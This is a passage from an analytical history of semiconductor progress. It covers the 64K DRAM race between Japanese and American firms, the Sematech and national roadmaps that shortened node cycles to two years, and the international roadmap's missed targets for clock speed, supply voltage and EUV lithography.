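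The contrast between cautious Japanese firms and reckless American ones is slightly overstated. Hitachi's 64K chip ran on a single five-volt supply, while earlier chips had commonly needed two or three voltages, and its salesmen promoted this heavily. Motorola and Texas Instruments also recovered quickly, redesigning their chips at great expense. In July 1981 the research company Dataquest ranked Motorola second in the world with 125,000 chips a quarter, behind Hitachi with 200,000 and ahead of Fujitsu with 100,000. Even so, Japan's share of the 64K market passed that of the United States in 1981, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. *Fortune* put the Japanese share that year at 69.5%, although the shares it gave for Motorola and Texas Instruments add up to more than its total for all American firms.

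One reading of this episode is that firms lost customers to competitors if they moved either slower or faster than the three-year cycle, because trying to innovate too quickly delayed their products. This would explain the steady pace well, since firms would have had a reason to correct errors in both directions.

The 64K generation gives much support to only half of this claim. The American firms that aimed too high did suffer for being late. But no firm brought out a working 256K chip in 1980 and found it unprofitable, and Hitachi, among the earliest with a 64K chip, did very well out of it. The episode does show that a large technical leap was a risky way to save time. Toshiba followed the cautious approach again in 1986, when it took the lead in one-megabit chips. Its design could use its existing 256K equipment, as Shimura recounts in *Toshiba’s Victory in Breaking “1M bit DRAM Wall”*.

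Although the American firms were late in 1981, they did not leave the market straight away. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *64K Dynamic Random Access Memory Components from Japan* (1985) records that American consumption of 64K chips rose from 45 million in 1982 to 287 million in 1984, which left room for latecomers. The price then fell from $3 or $4 in 1984 to as little as 30 cents in 1985. National Semiconductor effectively closed its 64K plant in Utah early that year, Intel stopped making the chips in March, and Advanced Micro Devices stopped in May.

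American firms accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling below a fair price. Time magazine reported that Japanese companies were charging $2 for 256K chips that cost an estimated $3 or more to make. The two governments then agreed on minimum prices. By 1987 Japanese firms had 80% of the DRAM market. A delay in one generation of chips had weakened the American firms, but a slump and a price war caused much of the rest of their decline.

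### Keeping pace because others will

Flamm suggests that Moore's law through the 1980s may have worked as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Companies based their technical plans on something close to Moore's forecast. They believed their competitors would keep to this timetable, so they kept to it themselves rather than risk falling behind. Their reason was probably not that the timetable would have been the most profitable one for a firm whose rivals ignored it. Flamm thinks DRAMs fit this account best, since everyone in that market had come to accept a new generation every three years.

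The example below uses invented profits to show what the argument requires. Two firms each choose between a slow and a fast schedule without knowing the other's choice. Each pair of profits lists Firm A's first and Firm B's second.

| | Firm B slow | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slow | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Firm A fast | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B is slow, A earns 6 by being slow and 5 by being fast, so A stays slow. If B is fast, A earns 1 by being slow and 4 by being fast, so A chooses fast. B faces the same choice. Both slow and both fast are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own schedule. Both firms would prefer the slow equilibrium, where each earns 6 instead of 4.

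Which of them they reach depends on what they expect. Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B will be fast. A's average profit is then

slow: 6(1 − p) + 1p = 6 − 5p

fast: 5(1 − p) + 4p = 5 − p

Going fast is better when 5 − p is greater than 6 − 5p, that is, when p is above one quarter. A fairly weak suspicion that the rival will hurry is therefore enough to make a firm hurry too. If each firm reads an article forecasting rapid progress and thinks there's a 30% chance that the other will act on it, both go fast and the forecast comes true. The forecast is self-fulfilling because both firms would have stayed slow if they had put the chance at 20%.

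Suppose instead that a firm that is fast while its rival is slow earns 7 rather than 5, perhaps because it gets high early prices and a long lead in experience. The average profit from going fast is then 7 − 3p, which is above 6 − 5p whatever p is. Both firms still go fast and earn 4 each, but now they would do so whatever they believed about each other, as in ordinary competition. An observer who saw only the two fast firms, or heard each of them explain that it had to keep up with the other, could not tell which set of profits they faced.

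The DRAM evidence seems to fit the 7 better than the 5. Early sellers got the best prices and moved down the cost curve first, and Hitachi gained from its lead because its rivals were late. If this was generally true, firms would have raced one another even without a forecast to guide them.

Ordinary competition does not easily explain why the interval was three years. If being first were always profitable, chipmakers should have tried for two and a half years, then two, until expense or technology stopped them. Perhaps those limits did stop them, and three years was how long the work took. Or the pace may have depended on suppliers. A chipmaker that is ready a year early gains nothing without new lithography machines, and a toolmaker that finishes those machines a year early has no buyers, so either one loses by moving first alone, as in the first version of the example. Expectations shared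 with suppliers could then have fixed the length of the cycle, while rivalry kept chipmakers from falling behind it. Flamm's observation about the matching cycles is consistent with this, but he offers no order books or plans from toolmakers that would confirm it.

### Whose timetable was it?

Flamm and Lécuyer disagree about whether the firms used Moore's law to plan. Flamm says companies planned around a Moore's law timetable through the 1980s. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer finds that Japanese firms followed their own rule about memory capacity, and that few American firms other than Intel planned around Moore's law.

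Lécuyer has the better evidence on this point. Flamm infers the firms' beliefs from how the market behaved and qualifies his conclusion with "perhaps". Lécuyer used Moore's papers and interviews with Japanese engineers, although he recorded the interviews more than thirty years after the events. Makimoto's memoir also supports Lécuyer. It describes competition that restarted with each three-year generation, and a company-wide effort to lead the world in 64K chips, without mentioning Moore's law.

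Over nine years, Moore's 1975 rate gives about 23-fold growth, while the DRAM rule gives 64-fold. A memory maker that had planned by Moore's rate from the mid-1970s would have been about three quarters of a generation, or a little over two years, behind by the mid-1980s.

This weakens the case for Moore's forecast as the cause more than it weakens the broader idea of a shared target. Firms could coordinate just as well, and perhaps better, around a rule that each new memory chip should hold four times as much as the last, because the rule described a specific product that customers were waiting for. Firms only needed to expect the same next chip at about the same time, whether or not they had read Moore.

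Intel seems to have moved towards the memory makers' rate. Lécuyer reports that in 1983 it switched to a target of fourfold growth every three years. Doubling every two years would have meant only about 2.8-fold growth in that time. DRAM makers had by then been quadrupling capacity every three years for about a decade, so Intel adopted the target after the industry had already reached that pace.

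At Intel the order was reversed, so its switch to a faster schedule is a useful test of whether a target could change a company's speed. The target called for doubling every 18 months. But by Tuomi's figures, transistor counts on Intel's processors grew more slowly once the 80386 family appeared in the mid-1980s, doubling only about every 33 months. That is a discouraging result for Intel's best-known product, though the target may have applied to what its factories could make and not to what its designers put on each chip, and progress might have been slower still without it.

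The target fits better with how Intel organised its work. Lécuyer describes the company's "pipelining" of processors, in which work on the next chip began before the current one was finished. If a processor takes four years to design and customers expect a new one every two, the company needs two design projects under way at any time. If the design time grows to six years, it needs three. Pipelining lets a firm keep a steady interval between products even as each one gets harder to design, provided that it keeps adding engineers.

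Memory makers also overlapped their chip generations. In February 1986, according to the news report *Japanese firms test four-megabit chips*, 256K chips were commonplace, Toshiba was shipping 100,000 one-megabit chips a month, and both Toshiba and NEC had made four-megabit chips in trials. Such overlap takes sustained spending, and in 1984 Japanese chipmakers invested the equivalent of about 30% of their revenue in new capacity, compared with 19% for American firms. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that better yields came from deliberate efforts to improve production rather than simply from making more chips.

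It is harder to show that firms spent this money to protect a schedule. Hitachi's directors wanted to be first in the world, and in 1984 demand for memory was booming. Either would be reason enough to build factories. The costly redesigns at Motorola and Texas Instruments fit the self-fulfilling account better, because both firms worked much harder when they were in danger of falling behind. But they were trying to catch Hitachi and Fujitsu, and would have had to even if nobody had expected a new chip every three years.

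The three-year cycle outlasted some large changes around it. Japan's joint VLSI programme ended in 1979, and its member companies went on to lead the next two generations of memory chips as competitors. After 1985 memory prices fell only half as fast as before, amid trade disputes and government price floors, yet the typical interval between nodes stayed at three years into the early 1990s. Neither the programme nor the price war, then, can have kept the cycle at three years. A shared expectation that the next chip would arrive in three years could have done so, as could a technology that took three years to develop.

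## The US national roadmap and the move to a two-year cycle, 1992–1998

Memory-chip makers kept to a three-year cycle for well over a decade without formally agreeing to it. In 1992 American chipmakers, their suppliers and the government wrote the cycle into a plan with dates, and by the end of the decade new nodes were arriving about every two years. If a new shared target can change an industry's pace, we should see the effect in this period.

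### How rivals came to plan together

By the late 1980s American chipmakers had fallen behind Japan in manufacturing as well as in the market. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Moore recalled that American plants got 80 to 90% of their wafers to the end of the production line, while Japanese plants got 98% through. Japanese plants also processed two to three times as many wafers in the same time with the same machines. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the industry's decline a national security issue. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, together put $100 million a year into a research consortium called Sematech, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, and the Defense Department matched it.

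Competitors that discuss when they will introduce new technology would normally worry about antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave registered research consortia a partial exemption. Before then, Moore said, chip companies had hardly told one another what they were doing, except at certain conferences. Once they could talk, they found they were all moving in much the same direction and working on essentially the same problems. Their plans were therefore already similar before anyone wrote a common one.

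Sematech started slowly because its members could not agree on what they wanted from it. It eventually concentrated on chipmaking equipment companies, many of which had only one product and lasted only as long as that product sold. In 1992 Sematech's new head, William Spencer, adopted a more specific goal, which *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes as cutting the time between new nodes in its members' factories from three years to two.

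The planning had begun before Sematech opened. Between June 1987 and March 1988, about 20 people from its future member companies organised workshops on the different parts of chipmaking. Spencer and Thomas Seidel, who was Sematech's chief technical officer, describe the workshops in *International Technology Roadmaps*. The lithography workshop aimed to print features of 0.35 micrometres by 1993 and listed X-rays as one way to do it. Sematech met that date, demonstrating a 0.35-micrometre process by the end of 1993. But in 1994 the industry decided to print such features with a kind of ultraviolet light it already used, which the workshop had not expected to work for features that small.

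A federal advisory committee then tried for a faster schedule. In April 1991 nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government met in North Carolina and drew up MicroTech 2000, a plan to put American chipmakers about one generation ahead of existing forecasts by 2000. People in the industry generally thought this was technically possible but doubted it would pay. The committee was about to close, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, to carry on the work. Moore, by then chairman of Intel's board, led the association's technology committee.

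The companies also had a political reason for a single plan. Owen Williams of Motorola, who chaired the group that coordinated the roadmap, said in an interview with Nesdore, in *Semiconductor Industry Association Roadmap*, that three groups had each been asking the government to fund their own programme to save the industry. The companies decided they needed to present a single position to the government.

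### From overall targets to dated needs

About 200 people attended the workshop in Irving, Texas, in November 1992, with Moore as general chairman. Eleven working groups covered subjects such as lithography, packaging and the wiring between transistors. Organisers sent out a draft beforehand. Over three days the groups alternated between separate and joint sessions, because a decision in one area could create a problem in another.

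They started from a table of overall targets covering 15 years. Features would shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007, in five steps of three years. The number of bits on a DRAM chip would quadruple at each step, and the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer would fall from $4.00 to $3.50. Each group then worked out what its technology would have to do, and by when, for the industry to meet those targets.

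The roadmap's planners set a cost target for lithography of 35% of the total processing cost. For the 0.25-micrometre generation, due in 1998, that came to $1.33 of the $3.80 total per square centimetre. A company designing a lithography machine now had a feature size, a date and a cost to aim for, and could start work years before a chipmaker placed an order.

Roadmap tables used colours to show how close the industry was to meeting each need, according to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. White meant manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody yet knew of one. Engineers called the red area the "red brick wall". The planners expected companies to fund development for the next two generations themselves and to share the cost of the two after that with universities and government, which would lead the search for ideas for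 the fifth.

A second edition followed in 1994, after a one-day meeting of almost 300 people in Boulder, Colorado. Its planners assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, according to Spencer and Seidel, but the participants could not agree on a slower rate, so the coordinating committee kept the historical one. The historical rate worked as a shared target partly because it was the only one everyone already knew.

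There is good evidence that people used these documents to make decisions. The 1992 workshop concluded that the industry was spending too little on design, testing and packaging compared with its factories, and in 1993 Sematech's board ordered new programmes in those areas. Sematech later organised all its research under the roadmap's headings, and the government used the roadmap to help choose which semiconductor research to fund. This evidence meets the first of the four tests more convincingly than any from the memory-chip race, where historians have had to infer most of the firms' plans.

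The roadmap could also narrow the range of technologies that researchers pursued. Williams said that before it existed, researchers guessed at what future chips would need, and some worked on technologies that would never meet the requirements. But he complained that funding agencies often treated the solutions in the document as the only ones worth funding, and said it was never meant to pick winners or losers. Garcia (1997) interviewed four people who had worked on the 1992 edition at Sematech, and her *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* instead described roadmaps as a way of picking winners and losers among technologies, though not among companies. It also listed "targets for acceleration" among their benefits.

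Nobody had to follow the plan. Kyu points out that it contained no budgets, no instructions for carrying out the research and no analysis of what customers would buy. It cost about $1 million a year to produce, compared with the $200 million a year Sematech initially spent. If it affected the industry's pace, it did so mainly by changing what companies expected of one another.

### Why suppliers needed a common date

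Suppose a new generation of chips needs eight technologies from eight suppliers, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready on the planned date. The chance that all eight are ready is

0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43%.

If better planning raises each supplier's chance to 98%, the chance that all eight are ready becomes

0.98⁸ = 0.85, or 85%.

A modest improvement by each supplier therefore doubles the chance that the whole generation arrives on time, from 43% to 85%. It also makes the outcome more regular, since the chance of meeting five dates in a row rises from about 1.5% to about 45%.

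The same numbers affect whether a supplier invests at all. A company that finishes its machine on time can sell it on time only if the other seven technologies are ready too. The chance of that is 48% if each is 90% likely to be ready, and 87% if each is 98% likely. A lender who would refuse to back the machine at 48% might well agree at 87%. If confidence in the date persuades more suppliers to invest properly, the date becomes easier to meet, so a published target could help bring about its own success without anybody having to race.

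The calculation also shows why marking unsolved problems in red helped. If seven technologies are each 98% likely to be ready and the eighth is only 50% likely, the overall chance is again 43%. Making the first seven certain raises it only to 50%, whereas bringing the eighth to 90% raises it to 78%. Without a common plan, the seven suppliers might not know that the eighth was in trouble, and might keep spending money on improvements that could not bring the generation forward.

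Real delays are not independent, however. A slump in chip sales could make all eight suppliers late together, and a roadmap would do little to prevent that. Chipmakers may also decline to buy the new machines. Moore gave the example of the move from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers. He said the industry had to make the change in "lock step", because toolmakers could not afford to develop separate generations of machines for both sizes. Yet some toolmakers invested in 300-millimetre machines before chipmakers were willing to accept the new size, and criticised Sematech for starting too early. A supplier that has lost money this way has good reason to doubt the next common date.

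### An early node and a revised target

The 1994 edition dated the 0.25-micrometre (250-nanometre) node to 1998, three years after the 350-nanometre node. Flamm reports that the 250-nanometre node arrived a year early, in 1997. The third edition, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), came out late that year. It reflected the faster pace by putting the 180-nanometre node in 1999, two years later, and had a section headed "Roadmap Timeline Acceleration".

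On this account, the published target followed the technology's pace. Williams described it the same way, saying that three years between editions had been too long because the technology had moved too fast, and that the group would go back to updating the document every two years.

One early node could also have been luck. Earlier memory generations had arrived a year early or late without changing the cycle permanently, so the later nodes are better evidence of a lasting change. The table compares the successive plans with Kyu's dates for new processes in microprocessors. The comparison is rough because the dates in the 1994 plan were for the first shipment of memory chips.

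| Node | MicroTech 2000, 1991 | Roadmap, 1994 | Roadmap, 1997 | Microprocessors, by Kyu's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1993 | 1995 | – | March 1995 |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 | January 1998 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 | October 1999 |
| 130 nm (120 nm in the 1991 plan) | 2000 | 2004 | 2003 | July 2001 |

In this series, the 250-nanometre node arrived on schedule in January 1998, the year set by the 1994 edition. It came 34 months after the 350-nanometre node. The first short interval was the 21 months to the 180-nanometre node, which arrived in October 1999, after the industry had adopted the two-year target. Judging by these processors alone, the target came before the change to a shorter cycle.

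The disagreement arises partly because a node has no exact starting date. Solid State Technology's *Are roadmap two-year cycles achievable?* (1999) puts the start of 250-nanometre production in 1997 and adds that manufacturers soon moved on to 230, 210 and 200 nanometres. With so many small steps, historians who choose different products or stages of production can date the same node several months apart.

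Even if the microprocessor dates are right, the 1997 edition is unlikely to have caused the quick move to 180 nanometres. In 1987, the planners thought they had to decide quickly on lithography machines for 1993 because new ones took so long to develop. Toolmakers who first learned of a 1999 date late in 1997 would have had less than two years. Most of the work must already have been under way, so the new edition probably recorded companies' existing plans.

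The 1997 edition also did not project a lasting two-year cycle. It scheduled a smaller step, to 150 nanometres, for 2001 and the full step to 130 nanometres for 2003, four years after 180 nanometres, with three-year intervals after that. Flamm describes the edition as calling for two-year intervals at 180 nanometres and at the nodes that followed, but its dates show a two-year interval only at 180 nanometres. Processors at 130 nanometres appeared in 2001, about two years ahead of the new schedule. Later editions, which the international industry drew up, also did not predict the pace well.

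Sematech's 1992 goal of a two-year cycle is more likely to have driven the industry's pace, because it came about five years before the first early node, which left enough time to develop new machines. The case is weakened by the roadmap that Sematech helped produce, which kept to a three-year cycle in both 1992 and 1994. A toolmaker who relied on the roadmap would have prepared for 1998, while one who followed Sematech's own projects might have prepared for 1997.

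### Racing the roadmap, or racing Korea

A three-year target could itself have sped up the cycle, if companies knew the date and raced to beat it. A firm that expects its rivals to meet the target in 1998 can gain a year of high early prices by meeting it in 1997. If every firm reasons this way, they all meet it in 1997 and none gains the extra year. This is consistent with Moore's own explanation, that chipmakers sped up because they wanted to get ahead of the competition.

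This would be closer to Merton's suicidal prophecy than to a self-fulfilling one, because companies believed the forecast date and their actions made it wrong. The forecast would still have influenced the pace, but would not have kept it steady.

Memory makers in the 1980s also knew roughly when the next chip was due and had just as much to gain by being early, yet the typical interval between nodes stayed at three years. So a known date cannot have been enough by itself to start a race that shortened the cycle. Something else must have made beating the date possible, or more urgent, in the 1990s.

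Flamm suggests that international competition may explain the two-year cycle. Korean companies had become major chipmakers and Taiwanese ones were growing quickly, so American firms had good reason to hurry with or without a roadmap. But Japanese competition drove most American firms out of memory chips in the 1980s without leading to a two-year cycle. Joint planning with suppliers, unlike rivalry, was new to the industry. This favours Sematech as an explanation, but it isn't decisive, because demand for personal computers was also growing rapidly in the mid-1990s.

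Companies everywhere could get the roadmap, so the question can't be settled by comparing those that had it with those that did not. Sematech had refused to admit the Japanese company NEC in 1988, and its members were all American when the first two editions came out. But the Semiconductor Industry Association gave the roadmap away free around the world. A Korean memory maker could read the same dates as Intel, and a toolmaker preparing for those dates could sell to both.

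Flamm also doubts that anyone can separate the effect of the planning from the effect of announcing it. The working groups may have solved problems that would otherwise have delayed a node. Or suppliers may have heard a large group of customers say that the cycle was about to speed up, believed them and prepared for it. Only the second is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the strict sense, but both would have made the same machines available early.

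By 2009 Flamm was more confident, and concluded that the roadmap appeared to have changed the pace of innovation. He still listed worldwide competition as a cause, and his main evidence was still the order of events. By his own account, he had helped shape the policy that encouraged Sematech to work with foreign companies while he was a government official, so he was not entirely detached.

Flamm looked for extra research effort by comparing research spending, as a share of sales, at Sematech's members and at other American chipmakers. After adjusting for industry conditions and the age of the firms, he found that the effect of membership was approximately zero. An earlier study by Irwin and Klenow found signs that members cut back on duplicate research, although economists have criticised its data.

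These results do not support the idea that Sematech's members met a tighter schedule by spending more than other firms. They might have got more from the same money by avoiding duplicated work and dead ends, as Moore said they did. The comparison also cannot detect an increase in spending across the whole industry. If the roadmap made members and non-members increase their budgets together to keep up, the difference between them would still be zero.

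### What a faster cycle was worth

Flamm uses a simple formula to estimate how much the faster cycle lowered costs:

cost per component = (processing cost per unit of silicon area × silicon area per chip) / components per chip.

He assumes that processing a square centimetre of good silicon always costs the same. With smaller features alone, each generation puts four times as many components on a chip that is twice the size and so costs twice as much, which halves the cost per component. If this happens every three years, the cost per component falls by about 21% a year (0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.79). If it happens every two years, the cost falls by about 29% a year (0.5^(1/2) ≈ 0.71).

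Tighter packing kept each new DRAM to about 1.4 times the size of the last. Flamm represents this with an ingenuity factor, K, which multiplies the chip's area. For DRAMs K is about 0.7. The cost per component is then multiplied by K/2 in each generation, and with T years between generations the yearly fall is

1 − (K/2)^(1/T).

| | New node every three years | New node every two years |
|---|---|---|
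| Smaller features only (K = 1) | 21% | 29% |
| With the ingenuity of DRAM designers (K = 0.7) | 30% | 41% |

If the figures in the bottom row held for ten years, a component's cost would fall to about 1/33 of its original level with a three-year cycle and about 1/190 with a two-year cycle.

The 41% figure depends on designers finding in two years the saving that used to take them three. If their ideas came at a fixed rate per year, the saving would be smaller and the yearly fall would be about 37%. The formula also leaves out any extra cost of replacing machines sooner.

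Price declines sped up by much more than the formula predicts. Flamm's 2009 study found that quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell by about 8% a year from 1991 to 1995 and 53% a year from 1995 to 1999. For microprocessors, the annual decline rose from 40% to 62%. Moving from a three-year to a two-year cycle should have added at most about 11 percentage points to the annual decline, but the decline in DRAM prices increased by about 46 points. Flamm thought much of the extra decline was temporary and pointed to swings in demand and fiercer competition.

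His figures for simpler products support this. Thyristors and rectifiers, which switch and convert electric current, do not depend on the newest nodes, yet the yearly fall in their prices went from about 1% to 13%. Something that affected the whole industry must have been pushing prices down at the time, so crediting the roadmap with the whole change in chip prices would overstate its effect.

For microprocessors, Flamm estimated that cheaper manufacturing of transistors accounted for roughly half of the fall in quality-adjusted prices, and better designs and other factors for the rest. He attributed between a sixth and a third of the manufacturing half, or about 8 to 17% of the total fall, to the change from three-year to two-year nodes. He noted that this underestimates what better manufacturing contributed, because smaller transistors can also be faster and he counted the extra speed under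 design.

The estimate measures the effect of the faster cycle, regardless of why the cycle sped up. Even if the roadmap was entirely responsible for the two-year cycle, it explains only a modest part of the improvement in microprocessors that customers saw in the late 1990s.

### Intel's hand in the targets

According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Moore and his closest associates established the national roadmap to set the direction and pace of innovation for the whole industry, including suppliers that Intel could not direct. Lécuyer concludes that their skilful management of the roadmaps strengthened Intel's competitive position and helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

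This could plausibly have worked. If suppliers develop machines for a date that the whole industry has accepted, Intel can buy them when it needs them, and other chipmakers, and in the early years the government, share the cost of development. A fast schedule also suits a company that can afford to re-equip its factories for every node. As Kyu notes, only the largest companies could make multi-billion-dollar investments every three years, and a two-year cycle would have left smaller ones even less time to earn the money back.

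The roadmap also appeared at a good time for Intel's main product. The Pentium, introduced in March 1993, had features of 0.8 micrometres, while the 1992 roadmap already put the leading edge at 0.5. By 1995, the year the roadmap gave for the 0.35-micrometre node, microprocessors had reached it. They had advanced more than two nodes in two years, but much of that was a one-time catch-up with memory chips, so it should not count as evidence that the industry's cycle had become faster. Still, the catch-up meant that Intel now had a direct interest in how soon the newest machines arrived.

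Moore influenced the roadmap process, but so did others. Garcia credits Moore with the idea of the roadmap, and Moore chaired both the committee behind it and the first workshop. Williams, who chaired the coordinating group for the 1994 and 1997 editions, came from Motorola, Intel's old rival in microprocessors. For the 1997 edition, the group invited 650 people to criticise the draft, and about half came. Lécuyer's account also draws on the memories of people from Intel, who would naturally remember their own part best.

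The roadmap's dates are hard to explain as Intel's choice of pace. With Moore in charge, the 1992 workshop set aside MicroTech 2000's faster schedule in favour of the traditional three-year cycle, which the 1994 edition kept. By Kyu's dates, microprocessors reached 250 nanometres in 1998, the year given in the roadmap. This counts against the possibility that Intel wanted a slow public schedule because it secretly planned to beat it.

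## Targets the international roadmap set and the industry missed or ignored, 1998–2016

Companies that meet a target might have done the same without it, so their success is weak evidence that the target caused anything. Targets that companies missed or ignored are more informative, and the international roadmap that replaced the American one had many.

In April 1998 the Semiconductor Industry Association invited the chip industries of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join its planning. The five regions revised the 1997 tables that year and published their first full edition in 1999, followed by new editions in odd-numbered years and smaller updates in between. Some 839 people worked on the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS. More than half came from chipmakers and about a fifth from equipment and materials suppliers.

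The planners based their main targets partly on the business case for keeping up the industry's historical rate of improvement, hoping to offset the caution of the technical working groups. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the chip design group, lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the process. The planners warned readers that it would be a serious mistake to assume every number would come true, especially the red ones, which had no known solution.

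That warning matters because we can't learn whether belief makes targets come true from a number nobody believed. For each missed target, we also need to know whether people acted on it.

| Target | Edition | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm node | 1999 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 32 nm node | 2001 | 2013 | 2010, in flash memory |
| Processor clock speed of 6.7 GHz | 2001 | 2007 | Not reached by 2016 |
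| Supply voltage of 0.7 V in fast processors | 2001 | 2007 | Still roughly 1 V in 2016 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, as one of several options | 2001 | 2007 | About 2019 |
| 450 mm wafers | 2001 | 2013 | Abandoned at the end of 2016 |
| New insulating material for transistor gates | 2001 | About 2005 | 2007 |

### The slowdown that never came

The 1999 edition of the roadmap called for a return to three-year intervals between nodes, with the 130-nanometre node due in 2002, three years after 180 nanometres. The planners had brought that date forward by a year in each of the last two editions, but the node arrived a year earlier still, in 2001.

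The 2001 roadmap accepted that 130 nanometres had arrived and again scheduled the next nodes at three-year intervals: 90 nanometres in 2004, 65 in 2007, 45 in 2010, 32 in 2013 and 22 in 2016. It projected that the length of the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, would keep shrinking on a two-year cycle until 2005. Kahng added the caveat "so we have said before" when he presented the three-year forecast at a summer school in 2002.

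He was right to be wary, because Flamm found that new nodes were still arriving every two years in 2009, despite repeated calls to slow down so that companies could earn more from each one. Flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, was due to reach 32 nanometres in 2010, according to roadmap slides by Allan (2010), three years before the date in the 2001 edition. The planners then scheduled a three-year cycle for flash from 2010 onward.

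Evidence from processors supports the same conclusion. SemiAccurate's *ASML stops 450mm dead* (December 2013) gave 2014 as the date for the 14-nanometre process. That would be six steps beyond 130 nanometres in 13 years, or one every 26 months. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The planners defined a node by half the distance between neighbouring lines on a DRAM chip, but chipmakers had begun to name their processes more loosely, and the spacing of the wires on processors shrank more slowly than the names suggest.

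The planners' rule for dating a node also meant that two fast companies could make the whole industry look early. They counted a node as being in production once two companies were making chips with it, provided the second started within three months of the first.

Even with those reservations, this is the clearest result so far on the second test, whether a change of target comes before a change of pace. The planners published a slower target at least twice, and the pace did not slow to match. They also had technical reasons to expect a slowdown. In 1999 they warned that the "red brick wall" of unsolved problems could stop further shrinking by 2005, and two years later they thought the industry might reach it as early as 2003. If companies simply followed the roadmap's pace, they should have slowed down, especially with those technical problems ahead.

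Competition is the most likely reason that they did not. The planners wrote in 2001 that companies often treated the roadmap's figures as dates to beat so they could lead the industry, which quickly made parts of the document obsolete. Flamm argues that no firm could easily slow down while there was a decent chance that its rivals would keep going. In the invented example from the memory-chip race, a firm hurried if it thought there was more than a one-in-four chance that its rival would hurry. A firm that had watched the industry beat three successive dates for the same node would have put that chance much higher, whatever date the next edition gave.

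Shared but unwritten expectations may still have kept the pace steady. Companies may have come to expect a two-year cycle from one another, and the roadmap's three-year intervals did not change that. But, as in the memory-chip race, ordinary rivalry would have produced the same behaviour.

### Clock speed and supply voltage

A processor works in time with a clock, and a faster clock lets it complete more steps each second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles a second. Clock speeds had been doubling with each node. Kahng explains that smaller transistors switched about 1.4 times faster, and that designers gained another factor of 1.4 by dividing the work into shorter steps, so less had to happen in each cycle. Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 2.

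By 2001, chip designers were running out of room to raise clock speeds by shortening the sequence of switching steps in each cycle. Engineers measure a cycle's length in delays, each being the time a simple standard circuit takes to switch. Kahng put the practical minimum for a processor core at about 14 to 16 delays. The planners therefore forecast slower growth, but they still expected clock speeds to rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

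People in the industry took such speeds seriously. The roadmap's 1999 edition set a target of 2.1 GHz for 2001, and processor makers were meeting it, according to Design & Reuse. Pat Gelsinger, then a senior executive at Intel, told a conference in 2001 that processors would run at 10 to 30 GHz within ten years. *Power is Getting Even More Difficult to Manage* (Kapoor, 2011) quotes him as adding that, unless something changed, these chips would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor.

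The problem follows from a standard formula. The power a chip uses in switching its transistors is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is the electrical capacitance that it charges and discharges in each cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. From 2001 to 2016, the roadmap's planned clock speed rose 17-fold while its planned voltage for fast processors fell from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. If C stays the same, power changes by a factor of

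17 × (0.4/1.1)² = 2.3.

The planners allowed the power of a high-performance chip to rise from 130 to 288 watts, a factor of 2.2. This made the targets roughly consistent with one another, provided the voltage fell as planned. At 1.1 volts, a chip running at the same clock speed would have needed about 2,200 watts.

The supply voltage did not fall as planned, because a transistor switches on only above a certain threshold voltage. If designers lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold never switches off completely, and its leakage current rises exponentially as the threshold falls. By Kahng's figures, the 2001 targets already implied a thousandfold increase in leakage per unit of transistor width by 2016. Designers also could not simply raise the voltage to reach the planned speed, because power grows with the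 square of the voltage, as Naffziger (2006) pointed out in slides for chip designers.

In the 2007 edition, the planners lowered their clock-speed targets. They started from 4.7 GHz for that year instead of 6.7 GHz, and cut the expected growth from about 17% a year to about 8%. They also made their voltage targets much less ambitious. Even at the new rate, clock speeds would have reached about 9.4 GHz in 2016, when fast desktop processors ran at around 4 GHz.

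Clock speeds missed their targets mainly because of physics, although cost set the exact limit. Processor makers could have removed more heat with more elaborate cooling, but by 2007 they had settled on a limit of around 120 watts because of the cost of packaging and cooling and the risk to reliability. Intel's senior managers and the industry's planners had both expected much faster clocks, and the industry had met its early targets on time, but neither the shared expectation nor the early success helped once lowering the voltage stopped working.

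The number of components on a chip could still grow. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, which Kahng had recommended in 2002 as a way to save power. Each core could run at a lower speed and voltage while the chip as a whole did more work.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines can print finer lines with light of a shorter wavelength. In 2001 the most advanced machines were moving to ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, uses a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres. Kahng's timetable lists EUV as one of several competing methods for the 65-nanometre node in 2007, and lists it again for every later node. Chipmakers began using it in volume in about 2019, about 12 years after that first date. The planners expected the industry to need something like EUV soon after 2007, though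 they had not promised that it would be ready that year.

Much of the delay came from the difficulty of making the light bright enough. The time needed to expose a wafer is roughly

time = dose × area / power,

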